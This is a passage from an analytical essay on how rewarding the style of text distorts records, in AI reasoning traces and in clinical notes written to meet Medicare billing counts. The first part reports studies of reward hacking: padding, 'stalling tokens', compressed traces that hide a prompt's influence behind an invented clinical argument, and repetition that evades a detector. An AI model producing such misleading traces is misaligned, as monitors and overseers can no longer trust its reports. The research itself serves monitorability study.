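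Graders may also prefer long steps, which adds to the problem caused by the combining rule. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened the steps of existing solutions by repeating them or having a model rewrite them in more words, without changing their meaning. Step graders scored the longer versions higher. The researchers then corrected a grader for this bias and had it choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. With solutions written by Llama-3-70B, its choices were 41% shorter than the uncorrected grader's and were right 61.5% of the time, up from 57.9%. Much of the length the original grader favoured was therefore useless. Simply subtracting points for length made the chosen solutions about 10% shorter and left accuracy almost unchanged.

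Newer graders can have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares correct answers of different lengths and finds that an older reward model favours wordiness, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise it. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated solution steps as correct less often than they were. The shortfall was 7 to 10 percentage points for steps of up to 200 characters and about 30 points for longer ones. The difference is partly because long steps tend to come late in a solution, where the model was harsher anyway. It was harshest on restatements near the end, with a shortfall of 44 points. A model trained against this grader would have an incentive to shorten its steps, and the summary a human reader would want might be among the first things it cut.

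Some developers have rewarded length directly, hoping for more thorough reasoning. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that lengthened its traces on hard questions by repeating itself. The reward increased length most when accuracy was low, so the padding appeared where the model most needed to reason. A penalty for repeated phrases led to shorter traces and better results. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports the same behaviour in a medical model, whose developers used a similar penalty.

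But rewarding length does not always have this effect. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that a model rewarded only for format and length, not for correct answers, improved at mathematics. Repetition was high at first, mainly because of formatting faults, then dropped after about 15 training steps and stayed low.

Padding is most likely to mislead a reader when it imitates careful thought. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call one form of this padding "stalling tokens" in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They warn that models rewarded for accurate and consistent reasoning may produce loops of self-correction that correct nothing. They also describe steps that a step grader would score as sound but that play no part in reaching the answer. Such text resembles the performative deliberation that Boppana and colleagues measured, but a survey like Wang and Tian's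 cannot establish how much of it is caused by grading.

### Rewards for brevity

Most of the pressure on length is now towards shorter traces. Sometimes a model can write less without losing accuracy. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a length penalty cut the average response on a yes-or-no task about stories from about 115 tokens to 17, and accuracy rose slightly, from 89% to 92%.

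*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracks how the relationship between response length and correctness changes during training. Early on, shorter responses are more often right, so a length penalty removes waste. As training continues, however, this advantage weakens, and the same penalty starts to push the model towards thinking too little.

Accuracy is a poor measure of what happens to the record, since a model can keep giving right answers while leaving out the reasoning that a reader needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured the record more directly in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions for 200 steps, with a length penalty that depended on the answer being correct. A judge model then scored the traces from 0 to 4 for coverage and legibility, the two scales that Emmons and colleagues devised, and the researchers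 used the geometric mean of the two scores to measure monitorability.

| Questions | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The score fell by about 8% on GPQA-Diamond. The traces were still mostly complete and readable. The decline slowed a little in the second hundred steps but did not stop. The fall was smallest on MMLU-Pro. The model had trained only on science questions, so the tendency to leave things out carried over to other subjects.

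Anwar and colleagues also tested which passages affected the answer. They cut traces off at successive points, had the model continue from each, and counted a passage as consequential if adding it clearly changed the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer. Compression shortened the average trace on GPQA-Diamond from 71 sentences to 24, while the share of consequential passages went from 29% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error. That share should have risen if compression had removed mainly padding, which suggests that it removed useful reasoning too. Anwar and colleagues then designed further training to restore monitorability, and it recovered part of what was lost.

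When graders reward style, the damage to reasoning traces is mostly omission. A judge that lowers the mark for coverage has noticed the omission, but it might give a misleading trace full marks.

Other experiments show that the way a developer asks for brevity makes a difference. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using three kinds of length pressure:

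- A fixed budget cut off any response that ran over it, but put no pressure on responses that were already short.
- A target length in the prompt cost the model points for missing the target in either direction.
- A relative reward favoured correct responses that were shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

To measure faithfulness, they had other models predict how the trained model would answer a related question, first without its trace on the original question and then with it. If a is the share of correct predictions, the score is

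(a with trace − a without trace) / (1 − a without trace).

For example, if the trace raises correct predictions from 60% to 72%, it has added 12 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the score is 30%. This tests whether the trace helps predict the model's behaviour, which is a weaker test than whether it matches the model's internal computation.

Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings. In one of the worst, a target length shortened Olmo3-7B's traces by about 70% and lowered its faithfulness score from 38% to about 21%. But the relative reward shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its score from 30% to 33%. The fixed budget shortened the same model's traces by 42% without lowering its score.

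Faithfulness fell mainly because the model's behaviour changed. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After training with a medium target length, it still presented glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. When asked the same question repeatedly, it gave its most common answer 84% of the time, down from 99%, and its faithfulness score on the task fell from 77% to 12%. Across all 15 settings, the change in faithfulness tracked the change in consistency much more closely than the change in length.

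Lewis-Lim and colleagues separately tested whether a monitor could detect from the trace that something in the prompt had swayed the answer. The monitor could usually still detect the influence of the user's own opinions when traces were 70% shorter. For misleading remarks added to medical questions, moderate compression did little harm, but the tightest length target lowered the monitor's score by more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 out of 1.

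These failures took two forms. With Qwen3-8B, the trace often stopped mentioning the remark. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the remark, up from 6% before training. With Qwen3-4B, the trace more often kept the remark but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. The second form is much closer to a hollow record, because the trace contains a clinical argument in place of the actual influence. The reward did not require this substitution. An argument for the answer was apparently enough to fill the shorter space, and the model could earn the points without admitting the influence.

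The proportion by which training shortened a model's traces predicted the loss better than their final length did. This fits the mixed results of earlier studies that Lewis-Lim and colleagues review. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed it on toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, but some of their models learned to exploit the reward while reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the word count may have missed this text.

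### Consistency and format

Written reasoning can also become unreliable when it is left out of the reward. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, trained a model on multiple-choice questions from a judicial examination, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of responses in which the reasoning contradicted the chosen answer, from 7% to 31%. In many of these, the model accepted several options in its reasoning but included only some of them in its answer. In others, it settled on one option and then chose another. No grader had read the reasoning, so a reward for its wording cannot have caused these contradictions.

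To fix this, they graded the text for consistency. A small general-purpose model read the reasoning and listed the options it endorsed. The model in training lost reward if this list did not match its answer, or if the reasoning gave no clear verdicts. The checker only had to understand sentences such as "option B is invalid", so it needed no knowledge of law.

Averaged over legal and medical questions, 91.6% of responses were consistent, compared with 75.3% under the answer-only reward. The share that were both consistent and right rose from 51.4% to 56.0%. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 59.3%, but recovered to 61.3% when the researchers also recombined easy questions into harder ones. Legal and medical experts rated samples of the responses on a five-point scale, and their average ratings rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.5 for correctness and from 3.1 to 3.2 for readability.

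For the first 15 steps of training, the researchers rewarded the model purely for style. It earned points for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not it got the answer right, which gave the checker clear verdicts to read. The researchers then dropped the requirement, and the model gradually went back to treating some questions as a whole but stayed consistent.

When they skipped this first stage, the same consistency reward did harm. The model wrote much shorter and more superficial reasoning that gave the checker little to fault. A weak checker had a similar effect. The 7-billion-parameter checker caught 94% of inconsistent responses, but one with 1.5 billion parameters caught only 40%, and the model trained against it drifted towards simple text that the checker could follow.

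Even at its best, this reward only ensures that the text agrees with the answer. A model could pick an option first, then write an argument that leads to it, and still pass the check. The reward makes the record more coherent, which helps readers, but not necessarily more faithful to the model's reasoning.

Format rewards place fewer demands on a response. Lin and colleagues also rewarded the model throughout for putting its reasoning and answer in the expected places. Rahman and colleagues gave no reward to a response unless it had exactly one marked answer and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Their best model, trained with this rule and a grader that checked each step, averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on the true answers. The two runs differed in more than the format rule, so the comparison shows only that the rule did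 not prevent good results, not that it helped. A rule like this is easy to satisfy honestly, probably because it constrains where the answer goes and puts very little constraint on the reasoning.

Developers may also want to control which language a model reasons in, since some models switched to Chinese. Rewarding a model for staying in one language would make its trace readable to more people, but it might also discourage any reasoning the model does better in another language. None of these experiments tested for that effect.

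### When a style reward does harm

The harmful rewards were mostly ones that a model could earn without working through the problem. Writing an opener or repeating a sentence takes almost no effort and fits any problem. But when a model has to give a verdict on each option, a checker can compare the verdicts with the answer and will catch a model that writes them carelessly. This protection depends on how good the checker is, as the two versions of the consistency reward show.

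A check on the final answer also helps, though it protects the answer more than the text. It stopped the "Happy Birthday" responses in *Stop Summation*, but Anwar and colleagues' length penalty also depended on correct answers, and the traces still lost reasoning. In another run, *Stop Summation* doubled the weight of the step scores while keeping the answer check on some problems. At step 361, long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers began to appear, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving such responses no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

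The effect of rewarding brevity also depends on how strong the pressure is. Moderate compression often left monitorability almost intact, and in a few settings it did not reduce faithfulness. But no single level of compression is safe for every model, because a cut that left one model's faithfulness intact lowered another's.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models answering questions with a single short answer. GPT-OSS-120B is the main exception, and its compression lasted 200 steps. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test agents, which take many actions and whose traces developers most want to monitor. Production runs are larger and combine many rewards, so a small preference for brevity or a confident tone could act for much longer while other pressures hide its effect. OpenAI found that accidental grading caused no clear loss of monitorability, which is somewhat reassuring but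 does not show what a deliberate style reward would do over a whole run. To find out, a developer would have to train two versions of a large model that differ only in that reward and compare each model's traces with its actions.

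## Clinical notes written to meet billing rules

From 1995, Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, set the payment level for a consultation partly by how many parts of the body the doctor's note covered. The count stopped affecting the fee for office visits in 2021 and for most other visits in 2023. It rewarded a feature of the text, much as a length reward does for a model's trace. However, an observer can sit in on a consultation and compare it with the note, which is not possible with a model's activations.

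### What the rules counted

The *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* graded a visit on three components: the history (what the patient reports), the physical examination, and the complexity of the doctor's decision-making. Much of the counting was in the review of systems, the part of the history in which the doctor asks about symptoms in one body system after another, such as the heart, the lungs and the skin. The guidelines listed 14 systems. A review of two to nine was "extended", and a review of ten or more was "complete". A general examination had to include findings on at least 8 of 12 organ systems.

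The *1997 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* kept the required count for the review of systems and made the count for the examination more exact by listing individual elements, such as inspecting the eyelids or examining the thyroid. For the top level of general examination, a doctor had to perform the listed elements in at least nine systems or body areas and document at least two in each, for a total of at least 18 entries.

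The Medicare agency and the American Medical Association answered doctors' questions about the first version of the guidelines in CPT Assistant's *Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services Questions and Answers* (1995). They explained that doctors did not have to follow the guidelines, but that Medicare's reviewers would use them to check that a doctor had provided the services billed. A doctor who expected a review therefore had good reason to write notes with the items reviewers would count in mind.

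The sums involved appear in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Coding Trends of Medicare Evaluation and Management Services* (2012), a report by the watchdog for the US Department of Health and Human Services. These were the top three of five levels for a new patient's office visit in 2010:

| Level | History | Examination | Decision-making | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Detailed | Detailed | Low complexity | $97 |
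| 4 | Comprehensive | Comprehensive | Moderate complexity | $151 |
| 5 | Comprehensive | Comprehensive | High complexity | $191 |

A comprehensive history required a complete review of systems, meaning at least ten, while a detailed history required only an extended review. If a visit met level 4 in every other respect but the note covered only nine systems, the history would count as detailed, the visit would drop to level 3, and the practice would lose about $55. Documenting a tenth system would avoid the loss, whether or not that system had anything to do with the patient's illness.

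Both sets of guidelines left the extent of the history and examination to clinical judgement and the nature of the problem, and neither told doctors to ask pointless questions. The count was supposed to measure how much work the problem had required. A doctor who asked about ten body systems because the case was puzzling would have met the requirement honestly.

### How a note could meet the count

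The guidelines also let doctors write less. After recording the patient's symptoms and any relevant symptoms the patient did not have, a doctor could cover the rest with the statement "all other systems are negative", but still had to have reviewed at least ten systems. In the examination notes, a doctor could write just "normal" for a part of the body without symptoms but had to explain any "abnormal" finding, so normal findings took less writing.

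Shortening the notes this way was sensible, since few readers want ten lines reporting nothing. But the wording is the same whether the doctor asked the questions or skipped them, so a reviewer with only the note can't tell which happened. The wording also fits almost any patient, just as "Thought process:" fits almost any problem put to a model.

Electronic records made such text even quicker to produce. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014) describes templates that fill in fields automatically and software that generates extensive text from one ticked box. It uses the term "overdocumentation" for inserting false or irrelevant material to make a higher bill look justified. Irrelevant material wastes the next clinician's time, and false material can mislead them about the patient.

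*The Electronic Medical Record and Fraudulent Billing* (Hoffer, 2023) gives an example of a false note. Hoffer, a physician, had referred a patient with sciatic pain to a neurosurgeon, and received a note describing a thorough history and a comprehensive examination, with normal findings for the back of the eye and the rectum. The patient remembered the surgeon lifting each leg, tapping the knees and looking at the scan. Patients can forget or misunderstand parts of an examination, so measuring how often notes are wrong requires an observer in the room rather than accounts like this one.

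### What emergency doctors did and what they wrote

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, had observers follow residents, who are licensed doctors still training in a specialty, in two American emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. To discourage the residents from changing how they worked or wrote, the researchers misled them by describing the project as a time-and-motion study of how residents take histories and examine patients. They revealed their interest in the accuracy of the notes only at the end. The patients knew the real purpose from the start.

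Twelve residents took part, with 20 patients each. Three withdrew, citing privacy, when they learned what the study was about, which left nine residents and 180 encounters.

Two recorders in each room captured the conversation, and an observer ticked off every step of the examination on a standard form. Two of the observers were emergency physicians. The other ten were undergraduates chosen from 28 applicants, and all ten had scored above 97% on a test using a filmed examination. The people who read the notes did not know what the observers had recorded. When a symptom could belong to more than one body system, the researchers counted in the doctor's favour, choosing the interpretation that gave the most systems for the conversation and the fewest for the note.

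The median note documented a review of 14 systems, but the median recording contained questions or answers about 5. The recordings confirmed 755 of the 1,961 systems in the notes, or 38.5%. This figure depends on how one interprets "all other systems negative", which appeared in 97 of the 177 usable notes. The researchers took it to mean that the doctor had covered all 14 systems. When they counted only systems that the notes listed directly, the recordings confirmed 707 of 1,304, or 54.2%. The phrase therefore accounted for a good part of the discrepancy, but nearly half of the directly listed systems were also unconfirmed.

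For the examination, the researchers counted only systems for which the note implied something an observer could have seen or heard. They counted "lungs clear to auscultation", which implies that the doctor used a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored". Observers confirmed 760 of these 1,429 systems (53.2%). The median note listed eight, which is also the minimum for a general examination under the 1995 rules. This match may be a coincidence, since the researchers' list of systems differed somewhat from the one in the rules.

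The researchers then compared the unsupported examinations with the reason for the visit. Each cell shows how many of the examinations in the notes had no support from the observers.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat examination | Heart and lung examination | Abdominal or genitourinary examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat complaint | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
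| Abdominal or genitourinary complaint | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

For patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, the matching examination lacked support in 3 of 55 cases, while the ear, nose and throat examination lacked it in 27 of 33. Totaled across the table, 7 of the 101 examinations that matched the complaint lacked support, compared with 75 of the 155 that did not match.

Invented text thus seems to collect in the parts of a note that serve mainly as evidence for a reviewer, while the parts that clinicians use stay fairly accurate. A doctor deciding whether a patient has appendicitis needs to feel the abdomen, and a surgeon who reads a false entry about it may soon discover the mistake. Nobody is likely to act on an entry about the same patient's eardrums, but it adds just as much to the billing count.

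Berdahl and colleagues had not validated this analysis beforehand, and some of the groups are very small. Part of the pattern could also come from observer error, because a quick look into the throat is easier to miss than pressing on the abdomen, especially for an undergraduate. Relevance to the complaint doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the residents usually did listen to the heart and lungs of patients with abdominal complaints.

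The study is also limited because all nine doctors were trainees from a single programme. The three withdrawals removed a quarter of the data, and doctors who were uneasy about their notes may have been more likely to leave. Senior doctors signed the notes and could edit them, and an observer following the resident might have missed something the senior doctor did. These problems could change the percentages considerably, but they are unlikely to explain why a typical note listed 14 systems after a conversation about 5.

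More important for the question of cause, the researchers collected no billing data, so they could not tell whether an unsupported entry had raised a bill. They also had no comparison group of doctors whose pay did not depend on the count. Their results are consistent with a payment rule that rewards extra systems, but also with a template that a hospital adopted to save time or to protect itself in court.

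### Copied counselling and the size of the bill

*Following the money*, a Boston study by Zhang, Shubina and colleagues (2013), found less sign of overbilling than the federal government had feared. It examined 155,168 primary care visits by 16,164 people with diabetes between 2000 and 2009 to see whether doctors charged more when they copied advice about diet, exercise or weight from an earlier note. The researchers had reason to doubt the copied advice, because earlier work on the same record system had linked freshly written advice, but not copied advice, to improved blood sugar.

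A doctor could also bill by time if the note gave the length of the visit and showed that more than half of it was spent on counselling. Copying both the advice and the minutes from the last visit's note would have been an easy way to claim a higher-paying level.

The researchers used software to find the advice in each note, and counted a sentence of advice as copied if it was identical to one in the same doctor's previous note on that patient. They found copied advice in 12,527 visits. They compared charges, adjusting for the patient's age, health, treatment and other characteristics.

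Among notes that recorded time spent on counselling, those with copied advice had 70.5% lower odds of a higher charge than those with new advice, and 46.1% lower odds than notes with no advice. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the doctors copied the old advice and the old minutes together, but chose the charge based on what they did that day. If so, the doctors billed correctly for visits that their notes described incorrectly.

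That result covers only the 2.2% of notes that recorded counselling time. In the rest, the odds of a higher charge were 40% higher with copied advice and 31% higher with new advice than in visits without any advice. The researchers attribute the link between copying and higher charges to complicated patients, whose history doctors have to repeat in every note and whose visits cost more anyway. That is plausible, but an observational study can't rule out that some of the copying was meant to support the charge.

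These doctors could gain from higher charges because some earned fees based on the level they billed, and most of those on a salary received a bonus tied to it. They also faced an annual audit. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a general practice of copying advice to raise bills, at least in two academic hospitals that audited their doctors. Zhang and colleagues mention that copied text in the review of systems or the examination could also raise a charge, but they did not test this.

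### Rising billing levels

The HHS Office of Inspector General found that doctors across the country shifted towards more expensive billing codes in all 15 types of visit between 2001 and 2010. In emergency departments, the share of visits billed at the top code rose from 27% to 48%. For office visits by established patients, the share billed at the top two codes rose by 17 percentage points. Medicare's spending on these services grew from $22.7 billion to $33.5 billion over the same period, though that also reflects more visits and higher payment rates.

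The report identified 1,669 doctors who used the top two codes for at least 95% of their visits, although their patients were similar in age and diagnosis to other doctors' patients. Medicare paid them about $108 million in 2010, roughly 0.3% of the total. Even if all of them were cheating, most of the shift towards higher codes must have come from other doctors.

Such a broad shift could have several causes. Patients may have become sicker, or doctors may have learned the rules and stopped charging too little. Templates may have made it easier to document work that doctors had always done, and also work they had not done. *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing* (Kerwin, Leighton and colleagues, 2016) cites a newspaper's finding that Medicare payments rose by 47% at hospitals that had received federal money for adopting electronic records, and by 32% at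 hospitals that had not adopted them. The paper adds that it isn't clear whether the software contributed to the higher codes. Hospitals that adopted early may also have differed in other ways.

A second review, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Improper Payments for Evaluation and Management Services Cost Medicare Billions in 2010*, judged whether bills were correct, which the 2012 report had not done. Professional coders read the medical records behind a random sample of claims and decided which level each record supported. They found the wrong code on 42% of claims and inadequate documentation for 19%. The Inspector General put the improper payments at $6.7 billion, or 21% of what Medicare had spent on these visits. Most of the wrong codes were too high, though some were too low, according to California Healthline's *OIG*, a news summary that cites the investigative outlet ProPublica.

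The coders compared each bill with the doctor's note but did not check whether the note matched the visit. An invented examination would have counted in the doctor's favour, and one the doctor carried out but forgot to write down would have counted as an error. The 42% therefore measures how well bills matched notes, and could be higher or lower than the share of bills that matched the care.

Medicare's routine reviewers had much the same difficulty. The January 2014 report says that 15 of the 18 contractors that checked Medicare claims told the HHS Office of Inspector General they could recognise overdocumentation in an electronic record. The Inspector General did not verify this. Only three used audit logs, which show who changed a record and when. A log can show that someone altered a note after the visit, but it can't confirm that the doctor examined the patient's ears.

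### Fraud, rule-following and habit

Hoffer considers the clicked-in examination to be fraud, and the word fits a doctor who knowingly bills for work that was never done. It is harder to apply to the residents in the emergency departments. Residents normally earn a fixed salary, so a fuller note would not have raised their pay. According to *Pitfalls of Extensive Documentation in the Emergency Department*, emergency physicians generally don't know how much credit a given patient will bring, because trained coders, often at another company, work out the level from the chart afterwards. A doctor can still know that longer notes tend to earn more, but under these arrangements residents probably did not consider how much each entry would earn.

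Berdahl and colleagues chose two hospitals to see whether local billing pressure affected accuracy. The same residents worked at both, and their notes were about equally accurate at each, even though scribes helped with nearly every note at one hospital and none at the other. This suggests that the residents carried their writing habits from one hospital to the other, though both sites belonged to the same training programme and followed the same national rules.

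For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a clinician and a sociologist spent about 100 hours watching surgical teams at an American teaching hospital and interviewed 15 staff, including all 11 senior surgeons on service. When asked what caused errors and overlong notes, staff pointed to unclear billing requirements. One surgeon defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!"

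Another surgeon built the standard templates for daily notes by going through the financial and legal requirements and trying to meet them all. To meet a payment rule, the templates included a set number of examined systems, with the skin as a separate entry because it would not count otherwise. The surgeon called these rules arbitrary and said none of them was very clinical.

Clinicians also wrote some text to meet rules that may not have existed. One surgeon had to record the depth and extent of every debridement (the removal of dead or damaged tissue) because the hospital's coders were convinced that payers required it. The surgeon was fairly sure that payers did not, but leaving the details out brought a stream of messages from the coders. Some staff believed that certain services required notes organised by body system, though according to Lee and colleagues those services did not.

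One senior surgeon always clicked "moderate" out of habit for the severity of patients on the ordinary wards, and relied on a colleague to know how to "really charge things". Staff who usually corrected their notes carefully stopped doing so on busy shifts.

Rule-following and habit are hard to separate in these notes because rule-following can become habit. A surgeon designs a template to satisfy the payer, and colleagues then use it for years without thinking about payment. The person who signs the note may not intend to deceive anyone, but the text is there because someone expected a grader to count it. The payer and the next clinician receive the same false entry whatever the signer intended. Similarly, training can reinforce a model's harmless-sounding trace even if the model never planned to deceive anyone.

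The interviews are limited as evidence about motives because the staff were explaining their own conduct at a single hospital, and billing rules are a more comfortable explanation for a bad note than haste or carelessness. None of these studies varied the payment rule while keeping the patients and software the same, as Baker and colleagues varied the reward for their models. The evidence that the count caused the false entries is how closely their location matches what the rules rewarded, along with the surgeon's account of building the templates.

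Lee and colleagues did their fieldwork between September 2024 and February 2025, after both rule changes. The templates still reflected a count of body systems that no longer determined the fee for most visits, and the surgeon who had built them still described the count as a requirement.

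## Notes copied forward from earlier notes

A statement about a patient can stay in the record after it stops being true, much as the surgical templates outlasted the payment rule behind them. Clinicians type only a small part of most electronic notes, and they can easily overlook a sentence they did not type.

### How an outdated statement survives

Templates supply a note's headings and ready-made findings, and one click adds laboratory results, scan reports or the list of medicines. In *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, Rodríguez-Fernández, Loeb and Hier (2022) blame these tools, along with payment rules and habit, for the length of American medical notes.

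Clinicians can also copy text from earlier notes. In the record system behind the Boston billing study by Zhang and colleagues, a button copied an entire note into a new one with the current date. Clinicians mostly copy from the latest note, according to *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017). A sentence can therefore pass through a long chain of notes.

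In this invented example, a patient who cannot swallow safely after a stroke spends a week in hospital.

| Day | What happens | What the doctor's note contains | Where the statement came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nurse inserts a feeding tube | "Feeding tube in place" | Typed |
| 2 and 3 | The tube stays in | The same sentence | Copied, and true |
| 4 | A nurse removes the tube in the afternoon | The same sentence | Copied that morning, when it was still true |
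| 5 | The patient eats lunch | The same sentence | Copied, and false |
| 6 | A new doctor takes over | The same sentence | Copied from a colleague, and false |
| 7 | The patient moves to a nursing home | A feeding tube, listed in the discharge summary | Copied, and false |

On day 5, the doctor copies the previous note, adds "eating soft food" and signs it. The software has imported that morning's temperature and blood results, so the note looks up to date. The nurse recorded removing the tube in a separate nursing note. On day 6, the new doctor finds five notes that mention the tube and may take them for five observations, although only the first doctor had to type the sentence. The nursing home then prepares for a patient who needs tube feeding.

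The false sentence stays in the notes because keeping it takes no effort, while deleting it requires someone to notice it. Nobody gains from it, and no grader asked for it.

Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues recount a real case with worse consequences, in which an admission note said that a patient would receive heparin to prevent blood clots. Clinicians copied the statement for four days, but nobody ordered the treatment, and the patient later returned to hospital with a clot in the lung. In another case, doctors in several departments repeated a mistaken reference to a gastroenterologist over seven years.

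### How much text clinicians repeat

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed all the electronic notes on adult patients at Penn Medicine, an American hospital group, from 2015 to 2020, a total of 104 million notes on about 2 million patients. Software marked any ten consecutive words as duplicates if the same ten had appeared earlier in the note or in an earlier note on that patient. By this measure, 16.5 billion of the 33 billion words (50.1%) were duplicates.

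The method catches lightly edited text. If a doctor copies a 30-word sentence and changes the fifteenth word, the software still marks the other 29 as duplicates. It misses paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher. Clinicians repeated their own text in 54% of cases and a colleague's in 46%, though some of the matches with colleagues may come from shared templates.

The share of text that was duplicated rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the collection began in January 2015, so text copied from a 2014 note would have counted as new.

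Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, compared each note with the same author's previous note on the patient and counted the words that appeared in the same order in both. They measured redundancy only in notes that had a suitable predecessor. Across about a million outpatient notes at an Oregon hospital, the median share of matching words rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. In a set of 2.7 million notes, median length grew from 401 words to 642.

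Some record systems also log how text enters a note. Wang, Khanna and Najafi used such a log to study 23,630 hospital notes written in San Francisco in 2016 in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017). The figures here come from Rule and colleagues and from *Copy, paste, repeat*, the American Medical Association's summary of the San Francisco study.

| How the text entered the note | San Francisco hospital notes, 2016 | Oregon outpatient notes, 2018 |
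|---|---|---|
| Typed | 18% | 29.4% |
| Copied | 46% | 14.7% |
| Imported or from a template | 36% | 55.9% |

Hospital doctors probably copy more because they write about the same patient every day. Steinkamp and colleagues similarly found more duplication in notes that clinicians update daily than in notes on single events such as operations.

In Oregon, about 15% of the text was copied, far less than the share that repeated the previous note. Templates must therefore have produced much of the repetition, and a hospital that restricted only the copy button would not have prevented that part.

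### Whether copied advice records a conversation

Repeated text can be true, and some of it, such as a patient's penicillin allergy, belongs in the record every year. Alexander Turchin and colleagues in Boston looked for evidence outside the notes to find out whether copied text described something that had happened. If doctors advise patients with diabetes on diet, exercise and weight, the patients' blood sugar should improve on average.

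Medical Xpress' *Lifestyle counseling and glycemic control in patients with diabetes* (2011), an announcement from the hospital, reports that patients whose notes contained copied advice controlled their blood sugar about as well as patients with no recorded advice. Only original advice was associated with better control. This finding is why Zhang and colleagues doubted copied advice in their later billing study.

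The doctors seem to have copied this text from earlier notes rather than from a template. In the billing study, copied advice was 76 times as common in notes on the same patient as in notes on the doctor's other patients.

The result may have arisen because the doctors did not repeat the advice at later visits, or because they repeated it as briefly and routinely as they recorded it. The patients may also have differed from the start. In the billing study, those with copied advice had more illnesses besides diabetes and spent longer with high blood sugar, an average of 50 months compared with 31. Doctors had also followed them for longer, which gave more opportunities to copy. Copied advice might therefore be partly a sign of diabetes that is hard to control. Turchin's comparison is good evidence that copied and original text mean different things, but weaker evidence that any particular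 conversation did not happen.

*Electronic Documentation of Lifestyle Counseling and Glycemic Control in Patients With Diabetes* (2015) used a sliding scale instead of classifying text as either copied or original. For 10,870 patients, the researchers measured how many characters would have to change to turn the advice in one note into the advice in the next, adjusted for length. Patients whose advice varied more reached their blood-sugar target sooner, according to HealthDay (2015). This may be because doctors tailored their advice more closely to these patients, but patients who were already improving may also have given their doctors something new to write.

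### Why clinicians copy

Steinkamp and colleagues defend copying as a rational response to how records are organised. The software requires a separate document for each visit and usually for each clinician. The reason a doctor stopped a drug may be in one of hundreds of notes, and copying it into the latest note puts it where the next clinician will look.

Steinkamp and colleagues support this argument by comparing types of note. Telephone notes contain little duplication but average only 42 new words each, so a reader has to open about a dozen to collect 500 new words. Doctors' daily hospital notes repeat a lot but keep most of the relevant information together. Banning copying would make readers open even more notes to gather the same information. The researchers would rather have clinicians edit one shared document, with software that keeps the old versions.

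This defence works better for facts that stay true than for facts that change. It justifies repeating the allergy but not the feeding tube, yet copying a note repeats both. Copying also worsens the problem it is meant to solve, because a longer record is harder to search, which gives clinicians more reason to copy what they need into the latest note.

Payment rules rewarded some of the copied text, but they can't fully explain the copying. Nurses' care plans at Penn Medicine were also mostly duplicates, although they don't determine a doctor's fee. In Oregon, redundancy rose over a decade in which neither the body-system count nor the hospital's choice of record software changed. Notes for visits billed at level 4 were 28% longer than those for level 3, after adjustment, but slightly less redundant. If doctors had copied text mainly to reach a higher fee, the level 4 notes would probably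 have been more redundant, though complicated visits also give doctors more new things to record.

Rule and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that clinicians who had joined the hospital more recently wrote longer notes. Among notes written in the same year, length increased by 1.8% for each year later that the clinician had joined. Newcomers may have started with longer templates or learned to write longer notes, but the study could not identify the cause.

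### Notes drafted by AI

An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a note for the clinician to check and sign. Because the draft is based on that conversation, it should depend less on earlier notes.

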